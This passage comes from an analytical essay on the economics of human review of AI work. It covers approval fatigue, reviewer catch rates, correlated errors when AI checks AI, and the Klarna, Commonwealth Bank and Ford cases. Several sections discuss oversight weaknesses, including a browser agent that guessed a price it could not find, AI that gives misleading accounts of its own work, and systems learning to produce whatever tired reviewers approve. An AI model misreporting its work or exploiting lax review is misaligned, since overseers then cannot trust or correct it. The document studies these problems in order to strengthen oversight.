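However, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the lost reviews had been stopping many serious errors, reversals should have increased. Perhaps those reviews were not worth their cost, or the AI reviewers did the job about as well.

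He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Counts of reversals and quick fixes miss some defects and incidents, and they miss code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. A surge in new pull requests also lowers the share that are reversals. In the model's terms, the study covers errors with a short t, which are the cheapest to verify. It supports the claim that human review falls behind but does not show that harm results.

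The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

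### How often people approve what agents do

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts in which the company's coding agent asks permission to act. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about operating system commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience.

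A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the same agent's plans, which suggests that they do read when there is something to decide. Anthropic suspects that many approve the individual prompts by reflex. In the model's terms, a user's budget for checking one command among hundreds is close to zero. Anthropic has a commercial interest in replacing the prompts, and its figures describe programmers, who can often undo a bad command. They are weak evidence of how a bank clerk would treat an agent's payments.

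### Whether checking must stay expensive

The core model takes the wage and B as given, although firms choose their own budgets and wages respond to scarcity. Catalini and colleagues relax both assumptions elsewhere in the paper. A firm's best budget then rises with its liability and its use of machine work, and falls as the machines become better aligned. In the billing example, raising the firm's share of the harm from a tenth to a fifth would double B to $30, so the firm would again pay for the $20 check. Scarcity can make checks more expensive. If an expert's pay rises faster than experience, for instance in proportion to S^1.5, doubling S multiplies pay by 2.8 and the cost of a check by 1.4.

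Firms that choose their own level of checking do not necessarily choose too little. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners decide how much AI capacity to install and how much verification to buy. Without a common risk of losses, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. But so would moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification, because useful output would stay about the same while the AI wasted less effort trying to raise its score. On this account, firms install too much AI capacity for the checking they do, so a rule that made them spend more on checks without changing their AI capacity might not help.

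Better tools can also cut the cost of a check. If a monitor exposed billing errors after two weeks instead of four, verification would cost $10 even with S down to 12, and the firm would start checking again. Catalini and colleagues accept this point, and give mathematical proofs as an example of work that people can check without knowing how the machine produced it. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doubts that limits on how firms use AI would survive competition, and recommends investing in tools that monitor its output.

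In software, tools have not yet solved the problem of having too much code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but its results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by AI-written code. These results are only correlations, and heavy workloads may be the reason teams try AI review.

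### Letting AI check AI

The most serious objection is that an AI could do the checking, an option Catalini and colleagues include in the model. The cost of an AI check is the computing it needs divided by K, so it falls along with the cost of automation. If checking the billing change took as much computing as writing it, the check would cost $1.20 instead of $20.

The paper responds that an AI checker that learned from the same data as the machine it checks will tend to accept the same plausible mistakes, so the firm records more verified work while its true alignment gets worse. In the model, AI checking multiplies η by a penalty well above 1. With a penalty of 4, τ in the earlier example would settle at 0.5 instead of 0.8 for the same gap of 0.05. The paper assumes this penalty rather than measuring it. The formula also works only if tasks checked only by an AI still count as unverified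 in g.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

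Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges, picking the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, a second judge with that correlation would catch only about four in ten of the first one's mistakes, while an independent judge would catch more than nine in ten. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge. A larger panel that mixed leading and weaker models had much less correlated errors but was right only 91.5% of the time.

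So a second AI adds less than it appears to, but a firm deciding whether to use one has to compare it with the people it would replace. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's automated check stopped 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it stopped, so people's errors overlapped with the machine's too.

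These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers weren't risking their own code. Someone responsible for a live customer database might read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

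## How many errors human reviewers catch

The account recovery example assumed that support agents stop 60% of thieves. If they stopped only 10%, each $4 check would prevent $2 of fraud, and even a firm that bore every loss should drop the check. The best argument for removing human review is that many reviewers catch closer to 10% of errors than 60%.

In the example, society breaks even on a $4 review once agents stop 20% of thieves, because the average fraud loss is $20. A firm that bears 40% of that loss, or $8, breaks even once they stop 50%. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, a rate that would fall short of both thresholds.

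### Whether people improve on the machine

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that compare a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 of them. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks that average down into a gain of 0.46 where the person was better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision tasks, while people creating content gained from the AI. It also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

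Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and draws 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Human-AI teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

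Where the AI is better, a loss means that people's changes lowered the experiment's score, which usually counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a machine gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right, and a reviewer corrects 20 of its 50 errors but spoils 30 of its correct answers. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, so the reviewer appears to make the results worse. But if each corrected error would have cost $20,000 and each spoiled answer costs $1,200, the figure used earlier for a wrongly refused account owner, the reviewer prevents $400,000 of harm and causes $36,000. A bank therefore can't use average accuracy alone to decide whether to review its large payments.

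Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, 227 radiologists assessed 324 chest X-rays, with or without an AI's prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but the clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Their August 2026 version reports the same experimental findings.

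Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a working hospital system through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Mortality probably can't show which explanation is right, since many misread scans do not kill the patient.

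### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can badly impair even expert judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists were normally right about 80% of the time. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong reading, their accuracy fell to between 20% and 45%, with a smaller drop among more experienced radiologists. A better AI can also lower the share of errors its reviewers catch. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and made worse choices, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

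This does not necessarily contradict the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists trusted the AI too little. People who cannot tell good advice from bad may follow some bad advice and also overrule some that is good.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation may expand the human operator's problems instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains. The operator must also take over when the system fails, after long periods of only watching it.

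The same could happen in account recovery. An agent who handles 120 requests a day learns how real owners talk about a lost phone. Once software releases 1,140 of the 1,200 daily requests, the remaining agent hears mainly from suspicious callers and has fewer honest ones to compare them with. Jarmak raises this concern about people who oversee software agents in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), but calls it an analogy with Bainbridge's work, not a measured effect.

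Approval fatigue sets in when someone has approved so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. Turan compares a safety program that requires approval five times with one that requires it hundreds of times. The reviewer reads all five requests from the first program, but by the three-hundredth request from the second, they are clicking by habit and let a malicious command through. The second program produces the worse result despite involving more human oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can decay in this way long before a failure exposes it. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders have started to worry about bored employees missing the mistakes of models that are usually right.

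### What checking costs the reviewer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. In effect, each reviewer applies their own version of the review rule. This account differs from the explanations above, which make missed errors sound like an unavoidable weakness of human attention.

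In five studies, 731 people recruited online had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepted.

Overreliance rose as the mazes got bigger and checking took more work. In the largest mazes, it fell when the AI highlighted its proposed path, because people could see where the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in smaller mazes, which were easier to check without it. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow than a highlighted path, and people who received them accepted more wrong answers. In a test with 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50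 cents instead of one cent.

A support agent whose pay is the same whether or not a thief gets through is closer to the one-cent condition, because the agent loses very little even if the firm loses a lot. But checking was unusually easy in the maze studies, because the highlighted path always exposed the AI's error. Reviewers don't have such a reliable way to spot errors when an AI gives a misleading account of its own work.

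### Checking the work of agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, people gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people affected noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

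In the second study, people judged finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong, using one of three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so this ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

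The third study compared the agent's usual display with a new one built around the checklist. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, which is not a meaningful difference in a study this small. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. People who caught an error were about 40 seconds faster with the new display. But people who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

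Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

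In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. But many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, and only 35 cases included a test that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, the reviewer saw the evidence and did not recognise it. One program, for instance, ignored refunds when it totalled a bill. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

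People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time on repairs, so the difference does not show that they would have caught the remaining defects if they had spent twice as long.

In the account recovery example, a 39% catch rate would prevent $7.80 of fraud per $4 check. The check would be worthwhile for society, but not for a firm that bears 40% of the loss, because the firm would save only $3.12. At the browser study's 54% catch rate, the firm would save $4.32, slightly more than the check costs. Real support agents could do better than these volunteers, who had no customers to protect, but they could also do worse. At least a third of the answers in these studies were wrong, while a support agent meets a thief only once in 1,000 requests and so has much less reason to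 expect one.

Very little of the evidence on catch rates concerns agents that work for hours, where one early mistake can affect hundreds of later steps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Yet in a survey of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Catch rates from ten-minute tasks may not apply to systems that run much longer.

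### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Catalini and colleagues expect experienced reviewers to become scarce because fewer juniors are learning the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect that doing oversight will also make experienced reviewers worse at it.

According to one argument, reviewers get worse at catching errors when an agent takes over work they used to do. A reviewer needs to know the task, understand what the agent is doing, and be in the habit of questioning it, and people keep these abilities by doing the work themselves. Approving one output after another instead encourages quick, habitual judgements. The reviewers' skills fade, and they approve more bad work. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, the system may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as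 confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Research on aviation and other automated work supports the claim that people lose skill and attention. For AI agents, the paper relies partly on users' own accounts and on early findings from related tasks, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The training loop is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured in a deployed system.

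Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers. Developers could have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, and could group related actions so that a reviewer judges them together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, and stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. Reviewers should not benefit from an approval. Most of these measures raise the cost of review, so a firm that is cutting costs has a reason to avoid them.

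Some experimental evidence supports prompting people to think before they accept an answer. Jarmak describes a trial with 199 participants in which such prompts reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and people liked the most effective prompts least. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the prompts also made people less willing to follow correct advice.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds.

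Better tools may solve part of the problem, but probably no display can make up for a long shift or a reviewer's lack of skill. In the browser study, a better display raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors. In the maze study, by contrast, nobody missed an error once the path turned blue, because the blue path showed people exactly where the AI had gone wrong. A system that could mark its own errors that reliably would hardly need a human reviewer.

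The last view is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. According to the paper, this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and AI trained on human approval inherits the reviewers' weaknesses. If those advances come, the review rule will favour fewer checks.

### How a budget cut makes review look useless

A firm can create the low catch rate that it later uses to justify ending review. Suppose the account recovery firm bears 40% of fraud losses. When reviewers spend the original four minutes on each request, a check costs $4 and saves the firm $4.80 in fraud losses, a gain of 80 cents.

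A manager then halves the time to two minutes, expecting to save $2 a request and catch as many thieves as before. The catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The firm's own fraud losses rise by $3.20 a request, but they appear later and in another department's accounts. The next year an auditor finds that the agents miss four thieves in five and that a $2 check saves the firm only $1.60, and recommends abolishing the check.

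| Time per request | Review cost | Catch rate | Fraud prevented | Net gain to society | Net gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | $4 | 60% | $12.00 | $8.00 | $0.80 |
| 2 minutes | $2 | 20% | $4.00 | $2.00 | −$0.40 |
| 1 minute | $1 | 4% | $0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.68 |
| No review | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The auditor's arithmetic is correct, but the auditor compared hurried review only with no review. The firm would have done best to restore the four minutes. Compared with the original arrangement, abolishing review costs the firm $960 a day and society $9,600. Even an auditor acting for society would recommend abolishing review once it had been cut to one minute.

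The catch rates in the table are invented, and the result depends on how steeply they fall. A two-minute check breaks even at a catch rate of 25%, so if halving the time only halved the catch rate, to 30%, the check would still save the firm money. A steeper fall is plausible if reviewers spend the first two minutes reading the request and only then start looking for problems. Time pressure can also do harm that a catch rate doesn't measure. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

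Some reviews work poorly even when reviewers have plenty of time. If the agents had stopped only 20% of thieves when they had four minutes, the firm would have been right to look for something better. A firm can find out whether its review has this problem only by measuring it at the staffing it was designed for.

### Conditions under which review works

Reviewers need enough time to do more than read the machine's conclusion. The time they need depends on the case, so a fixed quota is a poor guide. In the programming study, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

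Reviewers also need information that the machine did not supply. The clinical history helped the radiologists when the AI's prediction did not. A support agent who reads only the software's summary of a request will tend to repeat its mistakes, but phoning the number on file may provide information that the software had no access to. Some participants asked the coding agent to check its own work, which gave them a second assessment from the same source.

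Jarmak argues that the person responsible for a decision needs the power to reject the work, demand more evidence or narrow what the agent may do. Someone without those powers can be blamed for the decision but has little power to change it.

The firm should occasionally plant errors among the requests, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as a direct test of whether reviewers are still paying attention. If the firm added 12 fake thefts to each day's 1,200 requests, reviewing the fakes would cost $48 a day. After nine days, the firm could estimate a 60% catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Collecting as many real thefts would take three months, and the firm would learn of the missed ones only when owners complained.

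Planted errors may also keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although practice may explain part of the gain. The effect of a single obvious failure seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that an annual test would not be enough.

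The fakes have to resemble the tricks that thieves currently use, or agents will learn to recognise the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use against staff. The tests could also protect staff. If a firm had planted errors before it halved the time per request, it would have a record that agents caught 60% of them when they had four minutes per request. When the rate fell to 20%, the firm could see that the budget cut was to blame.

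## Who keeps the savings

If the account recovery firm replaces its ten reviewers with software, it saves $4,800 a day in wages but takes on new costs. Suppose the software supplier charges $1 a request, the firm keeps one agent at $480 a day for people the software cannot help, and complaints and rework cost another $480 a day. Suppose also that the software stops no thieves and that the firm bears a tenth of the harm, so its fraud losses rise by $1,440 a day. The net saving is then $1,200 a day.

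| Where the saved wages go | Amount per day | Share of each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | $1,200 | 25 cents |
| Agent for requests the software cannot handle | $480 | 10 cents |
| Complaints and rework | $480 | 10 cents |
| Firm's share of the extra fraud | $1,440 | 30 cents |
| Shareholders, customers and remaining staff | $1,200 | 25 cents |

In this invented example, a firm that announces only the $4,800 reports four times its net saving. If it later recruits and trains ten new agents at $15,000 each, it uses up 125 days of net savings. The table also leaves out the $12,960 a day in extra fraud that customers bear. Even if the firm gave them the whole net saving, they would be $11,760 a day worse off.

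### What decides the split

The net saving is $1 a request, and how much of it reaches customers as lower prices depends on competition. In a standard textbook model, n similar firms each choose how much to sell, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The market price falls by 1/(n + 1) of a dollar if one firm's cost per sale drops by $1, and by n/(n + 1) of a dollar if every firm's does. In a market with four firms, the first to cut review lowers the price by only 20 cents and earns a wider margin on each sale. Once the other three have copied it, the price is 80 cents below where it started. A monopolist would lower its price by 50 cents.

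Cutting review costs lowers a firm's most profitable price only if those costs rise with sales. If the firm employs the same ten reviewers however much it sells, dismissing them does not change that price, and shareholders keep the saving unless new competitors enter the market. Many online accounts are free, so their users can gain only through faster or better service.

The AI supplier's share depends on how easily the firm could buy from someone else. In the example, the firm would gain from the switch at any fee below $2 a request, so a sole supplier could take nearly all the benefit. Competing suppliers would push the fee down towards the cost of computing. The supplier can charge a fee only because customers bear most of the harm from fraud. If the firm had to bear all of that harm, it would not take the software even for free.

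For some tasks there may be no saving to divide. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, has said AI still costs far more than human labour.

Staff get a share of the savings if the firm would struggle to replace them or if they can block the change. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers union, argued in June 2026 that workers should share in carmakers' gains from automation. Reviewers who have already lost their jobs have much less bargaining power.

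Many reviewers work for outsourcing firms, which lose revenue when their clients automate. Meta, for example, has been moving work away from outside vendors. An outsourcing firm may keep some of that revenue by running the software itself. A firm paid by the hour has an incentive to review more, while one paid from denied claims has an incentive to deny more.

### So-so automation

Automation can reduce what workers earn as a group even when it makes an industry more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain this with a simple identity:

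wage bill = value added × labour share.

Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. Automation lowers costs and so raises value added, which increases demand for workers in tasks that machines do not do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Automation also moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share of value added. They call this the displacement effect.

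Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million and pays 60% of it to workers. Automation then cuts their share to 54%. If value added rises by 20%, the wage bill grows from $60 million to $64.8 million. If it rises by only 2%, the wage bill shrinks to $55.1 million. Workers as a group break even if value added rises by about 11%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", which displace workers but raise productivity only a little. Software that uses $3.60 of computing and engineering to replace a $4 human check is so-so automation, because it displaces $4 of wages to save 40 cents. Software that does the same check for 20 cents saves $3.80, which someone can spend on other work. One of their examples is automated customer service, which has replaced human agents even though people generally consider it poor. They did not measure its productivity,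 and they wrote before the current generation of AI.

Removing review can be worse than so-so. The account recovery firm gains $1 a request, which its accounts would record as a saving, but its customers lose $10.80, so the economy as a whole is worse off.

New tasks can raise labour's share again. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%. They infer these effects from changes in labour's share that wages and the cost of capital do not explain, so the estimates may include the effects of other causes.

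### Klarna's savings

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, has published unusually detailed claims about replacing customer service agents. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant powered by OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant handled two thirds of customer service chats and that Klarna expected profit to improve by $40 million.

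In its 2025 filing to sell shares to the public, Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of more than 800 agents, up from its earlier figure, and saved $39 million in 2024. The Information's *Klarna's Measly AI Savings* compares that saving with total expenses of $2.9 billion, of which it is about 1.3%. According to CXM (2025), chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski put the figures at 853 agents and about $60 million in November 2025.

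It is unclear whether the $60 million covers one year or the whole period since the launch. If it covers one year, the saving per agent replaced rose from about $49,000 to $70,000. If it covers the whole period, only $21 million came after 2024, and savings accumulated more slowly than before.

Klarna's costs were also falling before the assistant launched in February 2024. The newsletter Fintech Takes found in the filing that spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, and then to $203 million in 2024. The larger fall was in 2023, before the launch. The claimed $39 million saving is also more than the $37 million fall in 2024. Since Klarna was growing, it probably calculated the saving against what it would have paid for additional agents, not against the previous year's spending.

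These figures do not show how much Klarna paid OpenAI, what its own engineers spent on the assistant, or how many chats went back to human agents. The writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to a human. If many customers had the same experience, the assistant was partly screening chats for the agents it had supposedly replaced.

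### Where Klarna's money went

Klarna reported that the average time to resolve a customer's question fell from 11 minutes to two. Some of that drop may have come from people giving up or asking easier questions, which is impossible to tell from the average alone.

Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* contains a slight sign that merchants are paying lower prices. Commission income, which is mainly merchants' fees, rose by 8% while the value of goods sold through Klarna rose by about 16%, so commission fell from 1.87% of sales to 1.75%. A change in the mix of products or merchants could explain this fall as easily as savings from AI.

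Siemiatkowski promised Klarna's employees a share of the savings from AI. Fortune reported in December 2024 that he had won support for AI by offering faster pay rises while the total wage bill shrank. After Klarna's share listing in September 2025, HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief* reported that he expected total wage costs to stay flat as the workforce declined. If they did, everything Klarna saved on departing employees' pay would go to the remaining employees as a group.

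Klarna's full-time workforce fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 4,352 in 2023 and 3,422 in 2024, according to figures Banking Dive took from the filing. But Klarna also buys customer service from outside agencies, whose workers are not in its headcount. Some of the displaced agents probably worked for those agencies, and the promise of higher pay would not have helped them.

Shareholders' gains are hard to find in Klarna's 2025 accounts. Operating expenses before credit losses rose by 4%, partly because share-based pay increased by SEK 598 million. At the exchange rate implied by the report, that is about $61 million, close to the saving claimed for the assistant. The match is a coincidence, but it shows how easily an increase in another expense can offset a saving of this size. Credit losses rose by SEK 2.5 billion, and Klarna moved from a small net profit to a net loss of SEK 1.3 billion.

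Klarna reported in February 2026 that since late 2022 its revenue had risen by 104% while operating expenses had fallen by 8% and headcount by 49%. The assistant can account for only a small part of these changes. Siemiatkowski seemed unimpressed by small savings. When Klarna saved about $2 million by dropping software from Salesforce, he said investors cared more about growth, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

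### Whether Klarna reversed course

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when it organised customer service. "What you end up having is lower quality," he told Bloomberg (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna hired only two freelance agents, in a pilot scheme, and kept its general policy of not replacing employees who left. City AM's *Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO* reports that the company called the agents an "addition, not a rehire or reversal" and said it had never fully removed human support. By September 2025 Klarna was advertising more than two dozen jobs of various kinds.

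The assistant stayed in use throughout. Klarna's annual report, signed in February 2026, says it is available at all hours in more than 25 markets and that customers can ask for a human agent or a call back. That November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another assistant that finds products and buys them for the customer.

Klarna admitted a mistake about quality and made it easier to reach a person, but it kept the automation and later expanded it, so "reversal" is the wrong word. Its financial results don't show whether the original cuts were wise. Klarna (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $1.042 billion, up 27% from a year earlier, and adjusted operating income of $91 million. In the third quarter, its loss narrowed but it missed profit expectations, according to *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026).

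### Commonwealth Bank's disputed call figures

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 customer service roles. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the bank announced the cuts in July 2025, saying it no longer needed the staff because a new AI bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Members of the Finance Sector Union said calls were in fact increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Within weeks the bank cancelled the redundancies and apologised.

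Even if the bank's figure had been right, 2,000 calls a week is only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 roles. Unless the calls were long, that would hardly fill a person's day. The overtime would also have reduced the saving before anyone had left.

The union had bargaining power partly because its members could see how busy the phones were. They also had a tribunal in which to challenge the bank. Outsourced staff in another country might have had the same information but no way to use it.

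One of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, chose not to return after 25 years at the bank. She had helped test the chatbot's responses and said she had inadvertently trained the system that took her job, an example of what Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. The bank is still pursuing AI and has a multiyear partnership with OpenAI.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 several outlets, including The Next Web in *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), reported that Ford had brought back engineers after automated quality checks fell short. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, vice president Charles Poon said the company had mistakenly thought that AI and adjusted design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, acknowledged that automated quality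 systems had not achieved the results Ford wanted.

The word "rehire" is only partly accurate. The roughly 350 people joined over three years, and Rogelberg reports that they included workers from suppliers and former Ford employees. GoAuto reports that Ford promoted some of them. The executives' statements do not establish that Ford dismissed 350 inspectors, replaced them with AI and then rehired them.

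Ford also kept its AI vision systems, which run in 33 plants and use more than 1,000 cameras to check things such as hose and electrical connections and alert a worker to any problem. The veterans mostly do a different job, running weekly design reviews to find weaknesses before a part reaches the factory, training younger engineers and helping reprogram the AI. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, some of this is a new task that automation created. Motor1, however, suggests that the veterans are training their own replacements.

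Ford had a strong financial reason to hire the 350 veterans. By mid-2024, recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year. If each veteran cost $200,000 a year, an invented figure, all 350 would cost $70 million, which a 1.5% cut in recall costs would cover. Ford bears much of the cost of a defective car through repairs and warranties, so its loss share is far higher than the account recovery firm's.

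The early results are good but hard to attribute. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of initial quality, and it credits the engineers, AI and a change of culture. Recalls lag behind defects, and Galhotra could not say when the recall numbers would improve.

### Managers who regret the cuts

Surveys suggest other firms have been similarly disappointed. ITPro cites research from May 2025 in which half of companies expected to abandon by 2027 their plans to replace customer support staff with AI. It also reports that 55% of those who had cut staff in favour of AI admitted they had acted too hastily.

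The second result covers only organisations that made cuts, and it is unclear how many did. ITPro reports that a third of UK technology leaders had cut staff and come to regret it. If a third is actually the share who made cuts, whether or not they regretted them, and the 55% comes from the same survey, only about 18% of all the leaders thought they had been hasty. Regret is also an opinion and doesn't measure costs. A manager may regret losing experienced colleagues even if the firm saved money, and may not regret a cut whose costs fell on customers.

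Ivanova reports an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, which found that one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. Nearly two thirds said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. The survey covered all kinds of AI projects, and a project can fall short of its promised return and still be profitable.

Most of these examples concern ordinary service. A customer who gets a poor answer from Klarna's assistant or waits too long for Commonwealth Bank to answer the phone can usually try again, although a delay in reporting fraud could lose them money. The consequences of Ford's defects vary more. A worker can fix a loose hose in the factory within minutes, but nobody can undo a fatal crash caused by the same fault. Commonwealth Bank could cancel its redundancies within weeks because call queues exposed the problem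 almost immediately. A bank that wrongly releases a payment gets no such warning and may find out only after the money has gone.

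## Who pays when an unreviewed action goes wrong

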